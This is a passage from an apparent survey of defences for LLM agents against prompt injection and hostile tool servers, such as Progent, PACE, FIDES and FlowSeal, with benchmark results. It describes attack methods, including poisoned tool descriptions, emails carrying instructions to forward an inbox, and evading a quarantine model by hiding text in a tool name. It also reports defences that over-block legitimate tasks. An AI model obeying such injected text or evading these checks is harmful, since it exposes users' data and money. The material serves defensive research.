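Credentials can also protect the list of tools. In WebMCP, the protocol through which websites offer tools to an agent, a third-party script on the page can replace the site's own tools. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP-Phalanx*, propose that the browser prevent this as follows:

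1. When a script registers a tool, the browser gives it an unforgeable credential for that tool.
2. To replace or remove the tool later, a script must present the same credential.
3. The browser labels each tool according to its registration and behaviour, and the label determines how the agent handles it.
4. A *quarantine agent*, a model that can't call tools, reads suspicious descriptions and responses before a second model, which can, sees them.

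Attacks that replaced or removed a tool succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts without the credentials and in none of 20 with them. But a credential shows only that a script has it, not who wrote the script. A malicious script that registers a tool gets its own valid credential, and if it claims a name before the site does, it owns that name. A script that leaks its credential also loses the protection.

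As expected, the credentials did not stop malicious text. Attacks through descriptions succeeded in 69 of 80 runs with no defence and 71 of 80 with labels alone. The quarantine agent, which relied on a model's judgement, reduced this to zero and cut successful attacks through responses from 42 of 80 to 2. But an attacker who knew the agent's instructions got around it with 15 of 16 malicious descriptions by moving the message into the tool's name. The part of the system that relied on a fixed rule withstood every forgery the researchers tried, though they tested it in a software stand-in for the browser.

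WebMCP-Phalanx assumes a hostile script on an honest site. If the site itself is hostile, it is the legitimate owner of all its tools, so the credentials don't help.

### Rules written for each task

ScopeGate's rules are practical for a shop with one payout account, but a general assistant may get a different task every few minutes. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write the rules and a conventional program enforce them:

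1. Before the agent reads any outside content, the model writes rules based on the user's request and the list of tools. Each rule names a tool and the arguments it may have.
2. The program checks every call. If no rule allows it, the program blocks it and returns an error, so that the agent can carry on with the task.
3. After a response arrives, the model may propose new rules.
4. A *solver*, a program that works out logical relationships, compares the new rules with the old. Narrower rules take effect automatically, but wider ones need approval.

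If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that the rules *P* allow, a new set *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

so nothing can widen the agent's permissions without approval.

In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. In it, Alice asks the agent to post a summary of the user's recent emails on the chat service Slack, so Progent requests approval to read mail and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the rules automatically narrow to allow posts only to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Progent blocks the call because no rule allows sending email.

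The approval is the weak point here. Alice's legitimate request and the attacker's instruction both arrive in emails, and both call for wider permissions. The solver can detect that a request would widen the permissions, but somebody has to decide whether to allow it.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o, and on ASB, another benchmark, from 70.3% to 3.9%. Neither experiment tested the guarantee about wider permissions, because Shi and colleagues approved every request automatically to imitate a careless user. The low rates therefore come mainly from the model writing sensible rules. On AgentDojo, the initial rules reduced the rate to 2.5% without any updates. When a careful person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attack succeeded.

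Progent assumes that an attacker may control any tool response, so it covers much of what a hostile server can do. But the model that writes the rules also reads the tool descriptions, which Progent treats as trusted. A server that poisons its descriptions could therefore influence the rules before the agent makes its first call.

### Permissions that depend on where an argument came from

An email to Sam is fine if the user supplied Sam's address and suspicious if the address came from a review. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, check this kind of difference just before each call runs:

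1. The software freezes the call so that nothing can change it during the check. It compares each argument with values it has seen before, to find out where the argument came from.
2. It lists the effects the call would have, using a description of the tool that the system's operator trusts.
3. The *path check* looks for a route by which untrusted or protected data could reach a dangerous action, and proposes a way to cut it, usually by blocking the call.
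4. The *authority check* compares the effects with permissions derived from the user's authenticated request. These can limit the purpose, resources, arguments and budget. Nothing the model writes can create or widen them.
5. The software runs, changes or blocks the call and records the outcome for later checks.

PACE is designed for a more hostile server than the other defences are, since the attacker may write tool descriptions and schemas as well as responses. Li and colleagues argue that vetting such text in advance isn't enough. Two mail tools can have identical code but different descriptions, one with an instruction to use a fixed template and the other with an instruction to copy a password into the message. If a reviewer can't distinguish the tools from the available evidence, the system can't safely skip the check when the agent calls one.

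PACE was tested on eight benchmarks. One of them, MCPTox, puts its attacks in tool descriptions. Progent assumes those descriptions can be trusted, so the MCPTox results also show how it performs when that assumption is false. The table gives the success rate of the most effective group of attacks.

| Model | No defence | Progent | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 32.52% | 8.8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.54% | 20.42% | 2.62% |
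| GPT-5.6 Luna | 86.93% | 46.4% | 2.65% |

In the main comparison, PACE did worst on one version of another benchmark, InjecAgent, where 30.77% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna still succeeded. In a small test with attacks that adapted to the defence, none of 30 succeeded, compared with 21 of 30 against an undefended agent.

The paper's main guarantees apply to a stricter version than the one tested. The tested version can run a call that the path check would block if the authority check accepts it. A further experiment suggests why this version is less strict. With only the path check, no attack on a sample of AgentDojo cases succeeded, but the agent completed just 13.6% of user tasks, down from 76.8%. With only the authority check, no attack succeeded either, and the agent completed 64.6% of tasks. On the evidence so far, most of the benefit comes from comparing calls with the user's request,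 and tracing arguments adds little.

PACE also can't detect a tool's hidden effects, and its guarantees assume there are none. It would have approved each email that postmark-mcp secretly copied.

### Objections to confinement

Rules are hard to write correctly. An early version of ScopeGate let a payment through when the amount was the special value "not a number", because the comparison with the ceiling did not catch it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), in a critique of Progent, points out that hand-written policies are error-prone and that malicious responses might loosen the rules through updates. On the web, even working out which rules a task needs can expose the software to the attacker. *Prismata* (Villa, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) explains that this requires reasoning about the structure of a page, which is mixed with whatever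 the attacker has posted there.

Progent's initial rules avoid much of this difficulty, since the model writes them before it reads any responses. Blocking by default also makes mistakes less dangerous, because a missing rule usually blocks a useful action instead of permitting a harmful one. An organisation can add fixed rules that no task may override, such as a rule that agents never change a payout account.

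But blocking by default also stops useful work. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey by Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes a general trade-off between an agent's flexibility and its security. Blocking stops the most work when the agent has to learn from outside content what to do next. In *ATrust*, Zhang and Lu (2026) tested several defences on AgentDyn, a benchmark with many such tasks. With CaMeL, a strict system that derives its rules mainly from the user's request, none of the five models completed any tasks in runs without an attack. PACE did better, but on a sample of AgentDyn cases it still halved the share of tasks completed, from 66.7% to 33.3%.

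Zhang and Lu's own system, ATrust, uses a small trained model to divide each response into pieces and keep only those that the task needs, such as a login code. With GPT-4o on AgentDyn, this reduced the attack success rate from 37.80% to 4.37%, and the agent completed more tasks than it did without a defence. But this is a weaker kind of protection than restricting permissions, because an attack that gets past the filter can use all the permissions the agent has. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate rose from 3.61% to 12.11% when the attacker added a claim that the sources were trustworthy. ATrust is also designed for cases where service providers are honest and only the data they host may be malicious. A hostile server could return a false answer that is relevant to the task, and a relevance filter isn't designed to remove such answers.

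For most tasks, a better compromise is to start with narrow permissions and widen them when necessary. But somebody then has to approve the changes, and people may approve prompts out of habit. Lan and colleagues argue that asking users about every network request would remove much of the benefit of an agent, and that users often couldn't tell whether a request was legitimate. They offer no data on users, but their argument is consistent with earlier research on ignored warnings that Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite.

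The best answer is to ask users for approval less often. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of Progent's rule updates widened the permissions. Progent's results with automatic approval suggest that even a careless user would get considerable protection, at least on that benchmark. WebMCP-Phalanx would ask for consent only for tools in its least trusted category, but this part of the system was not tested.

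The hardest problem is harm that an agent can do within its granted permissions. Shi and colleagues placed this outside Progent's scope and excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steered the agent to a different but legitimate hotel. They reason that an attacker who controls the hotel information could mislead a person just as easily. This limit is fair for a permission system, but a user who ends up with the wrong hotel is still harmed.

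Narrower permissions can reduce such harm. An agent that may pay only known suppliers can't pay a stranger, even if a false invoice leads the model to try. This works when someone can list the acceptable values in advance, which is possible for account numbers but not for the text of an email. In the kettle example, the rule checks that the message is going to Sam, but not whether a sentence in it came from the malicious review. To check that, the software would have to track the sources of everything the agent writes.

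## Tracking untrusted data through an agent's run

Taint tracking labels each piece of data and carries the label forward when a program copies or combines the data. Most versions for agents build on Dorothy Denning's 1976 model of secure information flow. The model consists of the objects that hold data (such as files or variables), the processes that move it, a set of security classes, a rule for combining classes, and a relation that specifies which classes data may flow between. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, treats Denning's axioms as the theoretical foundation for a family of access controls that includes military and government security labels.

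Denning's classes form a *lattice*. Some classes are more restrictive than others, and any two have a *join*, the least restrictive class that is at least as restrictive as both. When a program combines data, the result gets the join of the inputs' classes, so a report that draws on a public leaflet and a secret memo is secret.

### Two labels and a rule for combining them

Agents need an *integrity label* to record whether data may influence actions and a *confidentiality label* to record who may receive it. *SPA* (2026), a paper on agents that keep data between requests, traces these labels to two models from the 1970s, Biba for integrity and Bell–LaPadula for confidentiality.

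In the scheme used by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, integrity is either trusted or untrusted, and confidentiality is a set of permitted readers. If *i* is the integrity of a piece of data and *R* is its set of readers, the join is

(*i*<sub>1</sub>, *R*<sub>1</sub>) ⊔ (*i*<sub>2</sub>, *R*<sub>2</sub>) = (the less trusted of *i*<sub>1</sub> and *i*<sub>2</sub>, *R*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>2</sub>)

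If Ann, Ben and Cai may read one file, and Ben, Cai and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cai may read a summary of both. If either file is untrusted, the summary is untrusted too.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find out whether their kettle has a safety recall and to tell Sam. The agent reads a recall notice on an outside web page, then opens the user's private file of receipts to check the model number.

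| Step | Label of the new data | Label of the whole context |
|---|---|---|
| 1. User's request | Trusted, anyone may read | Trusted, anyone may read |
| 2. Outside web page | Untrusted, anyone may read | Untrusted, anyone may read |
| 3. Private file | Trusted, only the user may read | Untrusted, only the user may read |
| 4. Message to Sam | Untrusted, only the user may read | Software blocks the call |

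Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. A consequential call may run only if all the data that influenced it is trusted, and data may be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The message to Sam breaks both. Only the confidentiality label would have blocked it if the agent had skipped the web page, and only the integrity label would have if the agent had skipped the private file. The agent may open the file at step 3 because reading it isn't a consequential action under these policies.

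The user asked the agent to tell Sam, so a strict confidentiality rule blocks a legitimate request. A more permissive policy lets private data out if the context is still trusted, assuming the user intended it. That doesn't help here, because the web page has already made the context untrusted.

### Why labels spread through a language model

In an ordinary program, tracking software can follow each value through each operation. But a language model reads its whole context at once, and nobody can reliably tell which parts affected which words of the output. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) concludes that tracking software can currently assume only that the output carries the labels of all its inputs. Soon every piece of data has every label, so the labels stop being useful.

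Computer security had this problem before language models. A 1969 scheme called the high-water mark gave a file the highest security level of any file open at the time. A dictionary became secret if someone used it to check a spelling while writing a secret report.

Tracking untrusted data can prevent an agent from finishing its tasks. Costa and colleagues tested simple tracking on the AgentDojo benchmark. An agent using GPT-4o completed 93.3% of the Slack tasks without protection, and 20.0% when the software labelled the whole context and enforced the policies. Travel tasks were unaffected, because most of the tools they need may run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaks.

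The obvious remedy is to work out which inputs affected the answer. SOPGuard, the browser defence described earlier, asks the agent's own model which sources it used. Costa and colleagues describe another approach, in which software looks for a smaller set of messages that leads to a similar answer, then generates the answer again from those messages alone. This is safer in one respect, because the messages it leaves out can't affect the new answer.

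Any method of tracking untrusted data has to deal with two kinds of flow. In *direct copying*, content from a source ends up in the agent's action, perhaps reworded, as when an attacker's address from a review appears in an email. A source can also influence the *choice of action* without leaving any content behind. A review might persuade the agent to forward the user's mail to an address it already had, and nothing in the forwarded mail would resemble the review. Comparing texts can reveal copying but not influence on the choice of action. Labelling the whole context covers both, which is why it blocks so much.

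### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft and published in May 2025, reduces over-tainting by keeping untrusted data out of the context in the first place. Its *planner* is the part of the agent that decides whether to query the model, call a tool or finish. A run works as follows:

1. A tool returns a result with labels, either one for the whole result or one for each field.
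2. If a field would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Other fields stay visible.
3. The model can pass the variable to another tool without seeing what is in it.
4. If someone has to read the text, the planner can send it to a *quarantined* model, which has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable that inherits the labels.
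5. The planner may open a variable, but then the context takes on its label.
6. Before each call, ordinary code fills in the variables and checks the labels against the tool's policy.

In 2023, Simon Willison proposed separating the model that has tools from the model that reads untrusted text. Costa and colleagues added to this by hiding only what would change the label, so the planner keeps as much useful information as possible.

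In the earlier task of emailing Sam a summary of kettle reviews, the reviews go into one variable and the quarantined model's summary goes into a second. The planner then calls the email tool with Sam's address and the name of the second variable. The call is trusted because the reviews never reach the planner. The message body is untrusted, which the policy can allow while requiring a trusted recipient. A malicious review can still spoil the summary, but it can't change who receives it.

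This doesn't work if the next step depends on what the text says. Suppose the user wants a replacement kettle if the reviews mention a recall. The planner needs that information, so FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no. The label then records the answer's type as well as its origin, and a policy may accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted prose. One bit is too small to hold an injected instruction, but if a reviewer has invented the recall, a false yes can still lead the agent to buy an unnecessary kettle.

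### What FIDES guarantees and what it costs

The formal guarantee for private data is called *explicit secrecy*. Let *g* be the combined effect of a particular sequence of calls on stored data, and let *d*<sub>1</sub> =<sub>L</sub> *d*<sub>2</sub> mean that two starting states look the same to someone who can see only public data. Explicit secrecy requires that

if *d*<sub>1</sub> =<sub>L</sub> *d*<sub>2</sub>, then *g*(*d*<sub>1</sub>) =<sub>L</sub> *g*(*d*<sub>2</sub>)

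As long as the same calls run, changing the secret data changes nothing an outsider can see. The guarantee doesn't cover which calls run, so if an agent reads a medical file and then opens a cancer clinic's website, the clinic may learn something even though the agent copied nothing from the file. Preventing this would essentially mean blocking every publicly visible action after the agent reads anything secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

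In the AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent. FIDES reduced this to 21 with policy checks off and to zero with them on. These counts exclude cases that the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| Model and defence | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, unprotected | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
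| GPT-4o, simple tracking | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o, FIDES | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| o1, unprotected | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
| o1, simple tracking | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% |
| o1, FIDES | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes 8 percentage points more tasks than simple tracking with GPT-4o, and 16 more with o1, a model trained to reason step by step. But it completes fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. Averaged across the four settings, completion falls from about 84% to 50% with GPT-4o, and from 84% to 61% with o1.

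Newer models may do better still, since some failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names or calling tools it didn't need. Other failures come from the design of FIDES. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but reading the file makes the context untrusted, so FIDES blocks the payment. In about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, the next step depends on the data. The yes-or-no answers might have helped with some of these, but the tested version did not enforce them.

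Labeling fields individually sometimes let the agent complete a task that would otherwise have been blocked. One user asked the agent to change a password if there was a suspicious transaction. The agent judged by the amount, which was trusted, and never opened the untrusted description, so FIDES allowed the change.

The finding that no attacks succeeded has two weaknesses. First, the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels matched the attacks perfectly. A real deployment would have to predict where attacks might appear. Second, the tested policies for consequential actions checked only whether the decision to make a call was trusted, not whether its arguments were. If the quarantined model read an account number from a false invoice, the agent could pay the attacker without breaking the policy. FIDES can enforce a stricter policy that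 requires a trusted account number, but this would also block payment of genuine invoices.

### Estimating influence from the record of a run

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, a system that examines the log of a finished run to try to find out whether a source affected an action. It treats some tools as *sources*, which may return an attacker's text, and others as *sinks*, which can do harm. For each call to a sink, it first looks for copied content by checking for a random marker added to the source text, for overlapping wording, and for similar meaning.

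If NeuroTaint finds no copying, it tests whether the source influenced the agent's choice of action. It replaces the source's text in the log with neutral filler and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call. It also stores origin labels with anything the agent saves to memory, so the origin of a note can still be traced days later.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios had a real flow from a source to a sink. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. It found 37 of the 40 cases that depended on influence without copying. A version of FIDES found 108 of the 200 flows and raised 106 false alarms. NeuroTaint scored 0.928 and FIDES scored 0.522 on F1, which combines missed flows and false alarms into a score from 0 to 1.

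The comparison is unfair to FIDES, which is designed to block risky calls before they run and assumes that anything in the context may have influenced them. False alarms are therefore to be expected on a test of actual influence. The missed flows are harder to explain because FIDES, as Costa and colleagues describe it, gives each call the label of the model's whole context, so it shouldn't miss influence within a single session. The tested version also flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which suggests a problem with how the researchers connected it. On two established benchmarks, the systems performed almost identically.

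NeuroTaint works only after the run, so it can't prevent an attack. It is better suited to investigating an incident or showing a developer which source led to which action. Its judgments about influence are also a model's guesses about what another model would have done.

### Learning what normal runs look like

Agent-Sentry acts before a call runs, and in place of fixed label policies it uses patterns learned from earlier runs. As Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, describe it, the agent's model must state where it got each argument, and whether it copied, derived or made up the value. Three checks follow:

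1. A classifier examines the sequence of calls and the sources of the arguments, without interpreting the retrieved text. It allows the call, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous.
2. An ambiguous call may run if its sensitive values, such as recipients and account numbers, have appeared in earlier harmless runs and also come from trusted sources this time.
3. A language model judges the remaining calls by comparing them with the user's request.

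The researchers built two versions of the first check, a trained classifier and a set of rules derived from past runs. They measured the share of harmless runs that Agent-Sentry let through and the share of successful attacks it blocked.

| Test | Version | Harmless runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own benchmark, unseen runs | Classifier | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, unseen runs | Classifier | 69.1% | 91.2% |
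| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, unseen runs | Rules | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, runs used to build the rules | Rules | 95.1% | 94.3% |

The figures in the last row, which also appear in the paper's abstract, come from building and testing the rules on the same runs. Sequeira and Iqbal justify this as a fair comparison with rival systems whose policies cover the whole benchmark. The rows for unseen runs better indicate how Agent-Sentry would handle new requests. The classifier's figure on the existing benchmarks is low partly because those benchmarks supplied only 126 harmless runs as examples.

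On the researchers' own benchmark, the language model had to judge only 3.1% of actions. But all three checks depend on the agent's account of its sources, which comes from the same model that has read the attacker's text. Agent-Sentry catches some false claims by searching the retrieved text for the value, but Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that this only reduces the problem. They also expect the final judge to miss a false invoice that looks like a real one. The rule-based version allows any call that matches no rule, so a new kind of attack might get through.

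### When someone asks for private data

An agent can also leak data to a person who talks it into sharing. Shim, Karim and colleagues (September 2026) studied this in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, using personal assistants that hold someone's private records. They devised requests that don't look like requests for information, such as an invitation to contribute to a shared document. With one defence based on instructions to the model, the assistants leaked at most 3.0% of sensitive items under earlier attacks but between 43.8% and 75.6% under the new ones.

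The FlowSeal defence registers private records in advance, along with their owners and permitted recipients. Code outside the model intercepts every attempt to write or share data. It allows messages to approved recipients and blocks messages to banned ones. If the recipient is unknown and the agent has read private records, a separate model compares the outgoing text with those records and labels the text "safe" or "blocked". This model doesn't see the conversation, so the person making the request can't use the conversation to influence its decision.

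FlowSeal reduced leaks under the three new attacks to between 0.5% and 2.3%. With FlowSeal, the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9% with the least restrictive rival defence. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, one of the attacks leaked 34.7% of items past another defence and none past FlowSeal.

The researchers also tested FlowSeal with the checking model replaced by a fixed answer. When the answer was always "blocked", the agent completed no harmless tasks. When it was always "safe", 24.9% of sensitive items leaked under one attack, compared with 0.5% for the full system. Every recipient in this test was unknown, so the labels could show only that the agent had read something private, and the full system relied entirely on the checking model to distinguish harmless messages from leaks.

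FlowSeal is also overcautious when sharing is legitimate. In a test where the owner would have agreed to every disclosure, the agent shared the requested records in 32.7% of cases, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% with four rival defences. The agent often didn't ask the owner.

Costa and colleagues describe ordinary code making the policy check in FIDES, which doesn't match Shim and colleagues' claim that FIDES leaves all policy enforcement to the language model. FlowSeal addresses a different threat. It assumes honest tools and excludes prompt injection, so its results don't show how well it would resist a hostile server.

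| System | When it acts | What makes the decision | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Before each call | Fixed rules applied to labels | No direct flow of data that the policy forbids, if the labels are correct |
| FlowSeal | Before data goes out | Fixed rules, then a model if the recipient is unknown | No private record reaches an unauthorised recipient, unless the model makes a mistake |
| Agent-Sentry | Before each action | Learned patterns, then known values, then a model | None |
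| NeuroTaint | After the run | Text comparison, then a model | None |

### Who assigns the labels

In all of these systems, someone must decide what is trusted. Costa and colleagues assume that labels come with the data or that software can infer them, for example by treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. Their format puts labels in a metadata field of the tool's result. If a hostile server filled in that field, the labels would be as unreliable as MCP's proposed trust annotations. In the FIDES experiments, code wrapped around each tool assigned the labels. This approach is safer as long as the client's developer controls that code.

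A client can always identify the connection a reply came through, so it can label everything from the review server as untrusted, even if the server marks it as trusted. This is reliable, but it is crude because a shop's own product data from that server gets the same label as strangers' reviews.

Many tools have no labels. *APPA* (2026), which is designed for this situation, does not trust replies from unvetted outside tools. It records the data's known restrictions and the sources that nobody has classified yet. Its checks are conservative, so a call that passes while some sources are unclassified would also pass once they were labelled. Developers can therefore add labels gradually. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) records the names of the sources that influenced the data. In its example, an agent reads a page from an outside site, the site's name becomes part of the integrity label,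 and the software refuses an action that only the user's own data may influence.

Tool descriptions are a harder case, because the model reads them before it does anything. The formal model in FIDES has a label for the list of tools, but the planner always sets it to trusted and public, so a poisoned description could direct the planner without affecting any label. If the planner marked a stranger's description as untrusted, every later call would be untrusted too, and the agent could not take any consequential action. PACE, from the previous section, assumes that descriptions may be hostile and compares each call with the user's request.

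Confidentiality labels must also account for the server. If the policy for an email lists only Sam as a recipient, it omits the mail server's operator, who also receives the message. Such a policy would have allowed every email that postmark-mcp secretly copied, even with correct labels. Listing the operator as a reader would at least make the user or their employer decide whether to trust that operator with private mail.

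### Relaxing labels without losing the protection

Labels can only become more restrictive as data is combined, so a useful system needs some way to relax them, even though attackers may exploit each exception. Security researchers call relaxing a label *declassification* when it lets private data out and *endorsement* when it lets untrusted data influence an action.

The safest exceptions rely on something the attacker can't change. A yes-or-no answer limits how much an attacker can convey, whatever the text says. The owner of private data can approve a particular disclosure, but may approve too readily if asked too often. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that a valid signature, for example on technical documentation or a known maintainer's code change, could justify a narrower label. A signature protects against impostors but not against a maintainer who turns hostile,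 as the jqwik case shows.

Exceptions based on a model's judgement are more flexible but less certain. Costa and colleagues say a system could mark a document as trusted after a prompt injection detector has passed it, but warn that this could weaken the guarantee. The detectors tested on web pages, such as BrowseSafe, missed enough attacks to make that a serious concern. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also proposes soft labels, which would estimate how much of an output's information came from each source. A system could then ignore very small amounts of information from untrusted text, though even these can be enough to redirect a payment.

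Another approach keeps the labels unchanged and gives the part of the agent that reads untrusted data a little more freedom. Under Willison's proposal, the quarantined model can't use any tools, but *Language-Based Agent Control* lets it use some, because the labels restrict which tools it may call after it has read something untrusted. For example, it could look up a public product page but not send an email.

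### Running costs

The measured delays and costs of these systems are mostly small. NeuroTaint adds an average of 0.25 seconds per run, after the agent has finished. Agent-Sentry's checks add an average of 0.073 seconds because its language model, which takes more than a second, is rarely needed. That average excludes the extra text the agent writes to report its sources. FlowSeal raised the cost of a run from $0.092 to $0.109 and the delay by 37%, mainly because the agent tried again after FlowSeal blocked a message.

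Costa and colleagues didn't optimise FIDES for speed or report how long it takes. It needs extra model calls whenever the planner queries the quarantined model, and the tested version ran these queries one at a time. A larger drawback is that the agent can't complete some tasks. Somebody also has to write and maintain labels and policies for every tool.

### Correct labels on false data

A label can correctly identify where data came from even when the data is wrong. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, distinguish the evidence that supports a conclusion from the events that led to it. A tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting any conclusion.

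In the earlier example, a shop that has dealt with the supplier for years might reasonably label reports from the supplier's stock service as trusted. If the service then gives a false report, the label still describes the source accurately, and every policy check passes. If the shop had labelled the service as untrusted, the software could have stopped the false report from triggering a purchase, but it would have stopped true reports as well.

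Kim and colleagues list malicious data and injected instructions as separate ways to attack an agent. In their example of malicious data, an attacker supplies a value for a payment. A strict integrity policy stops that attack if the value is labeled untrusted. If a trusted source supplies the wrong value, the shop needs a second source to detect the error.
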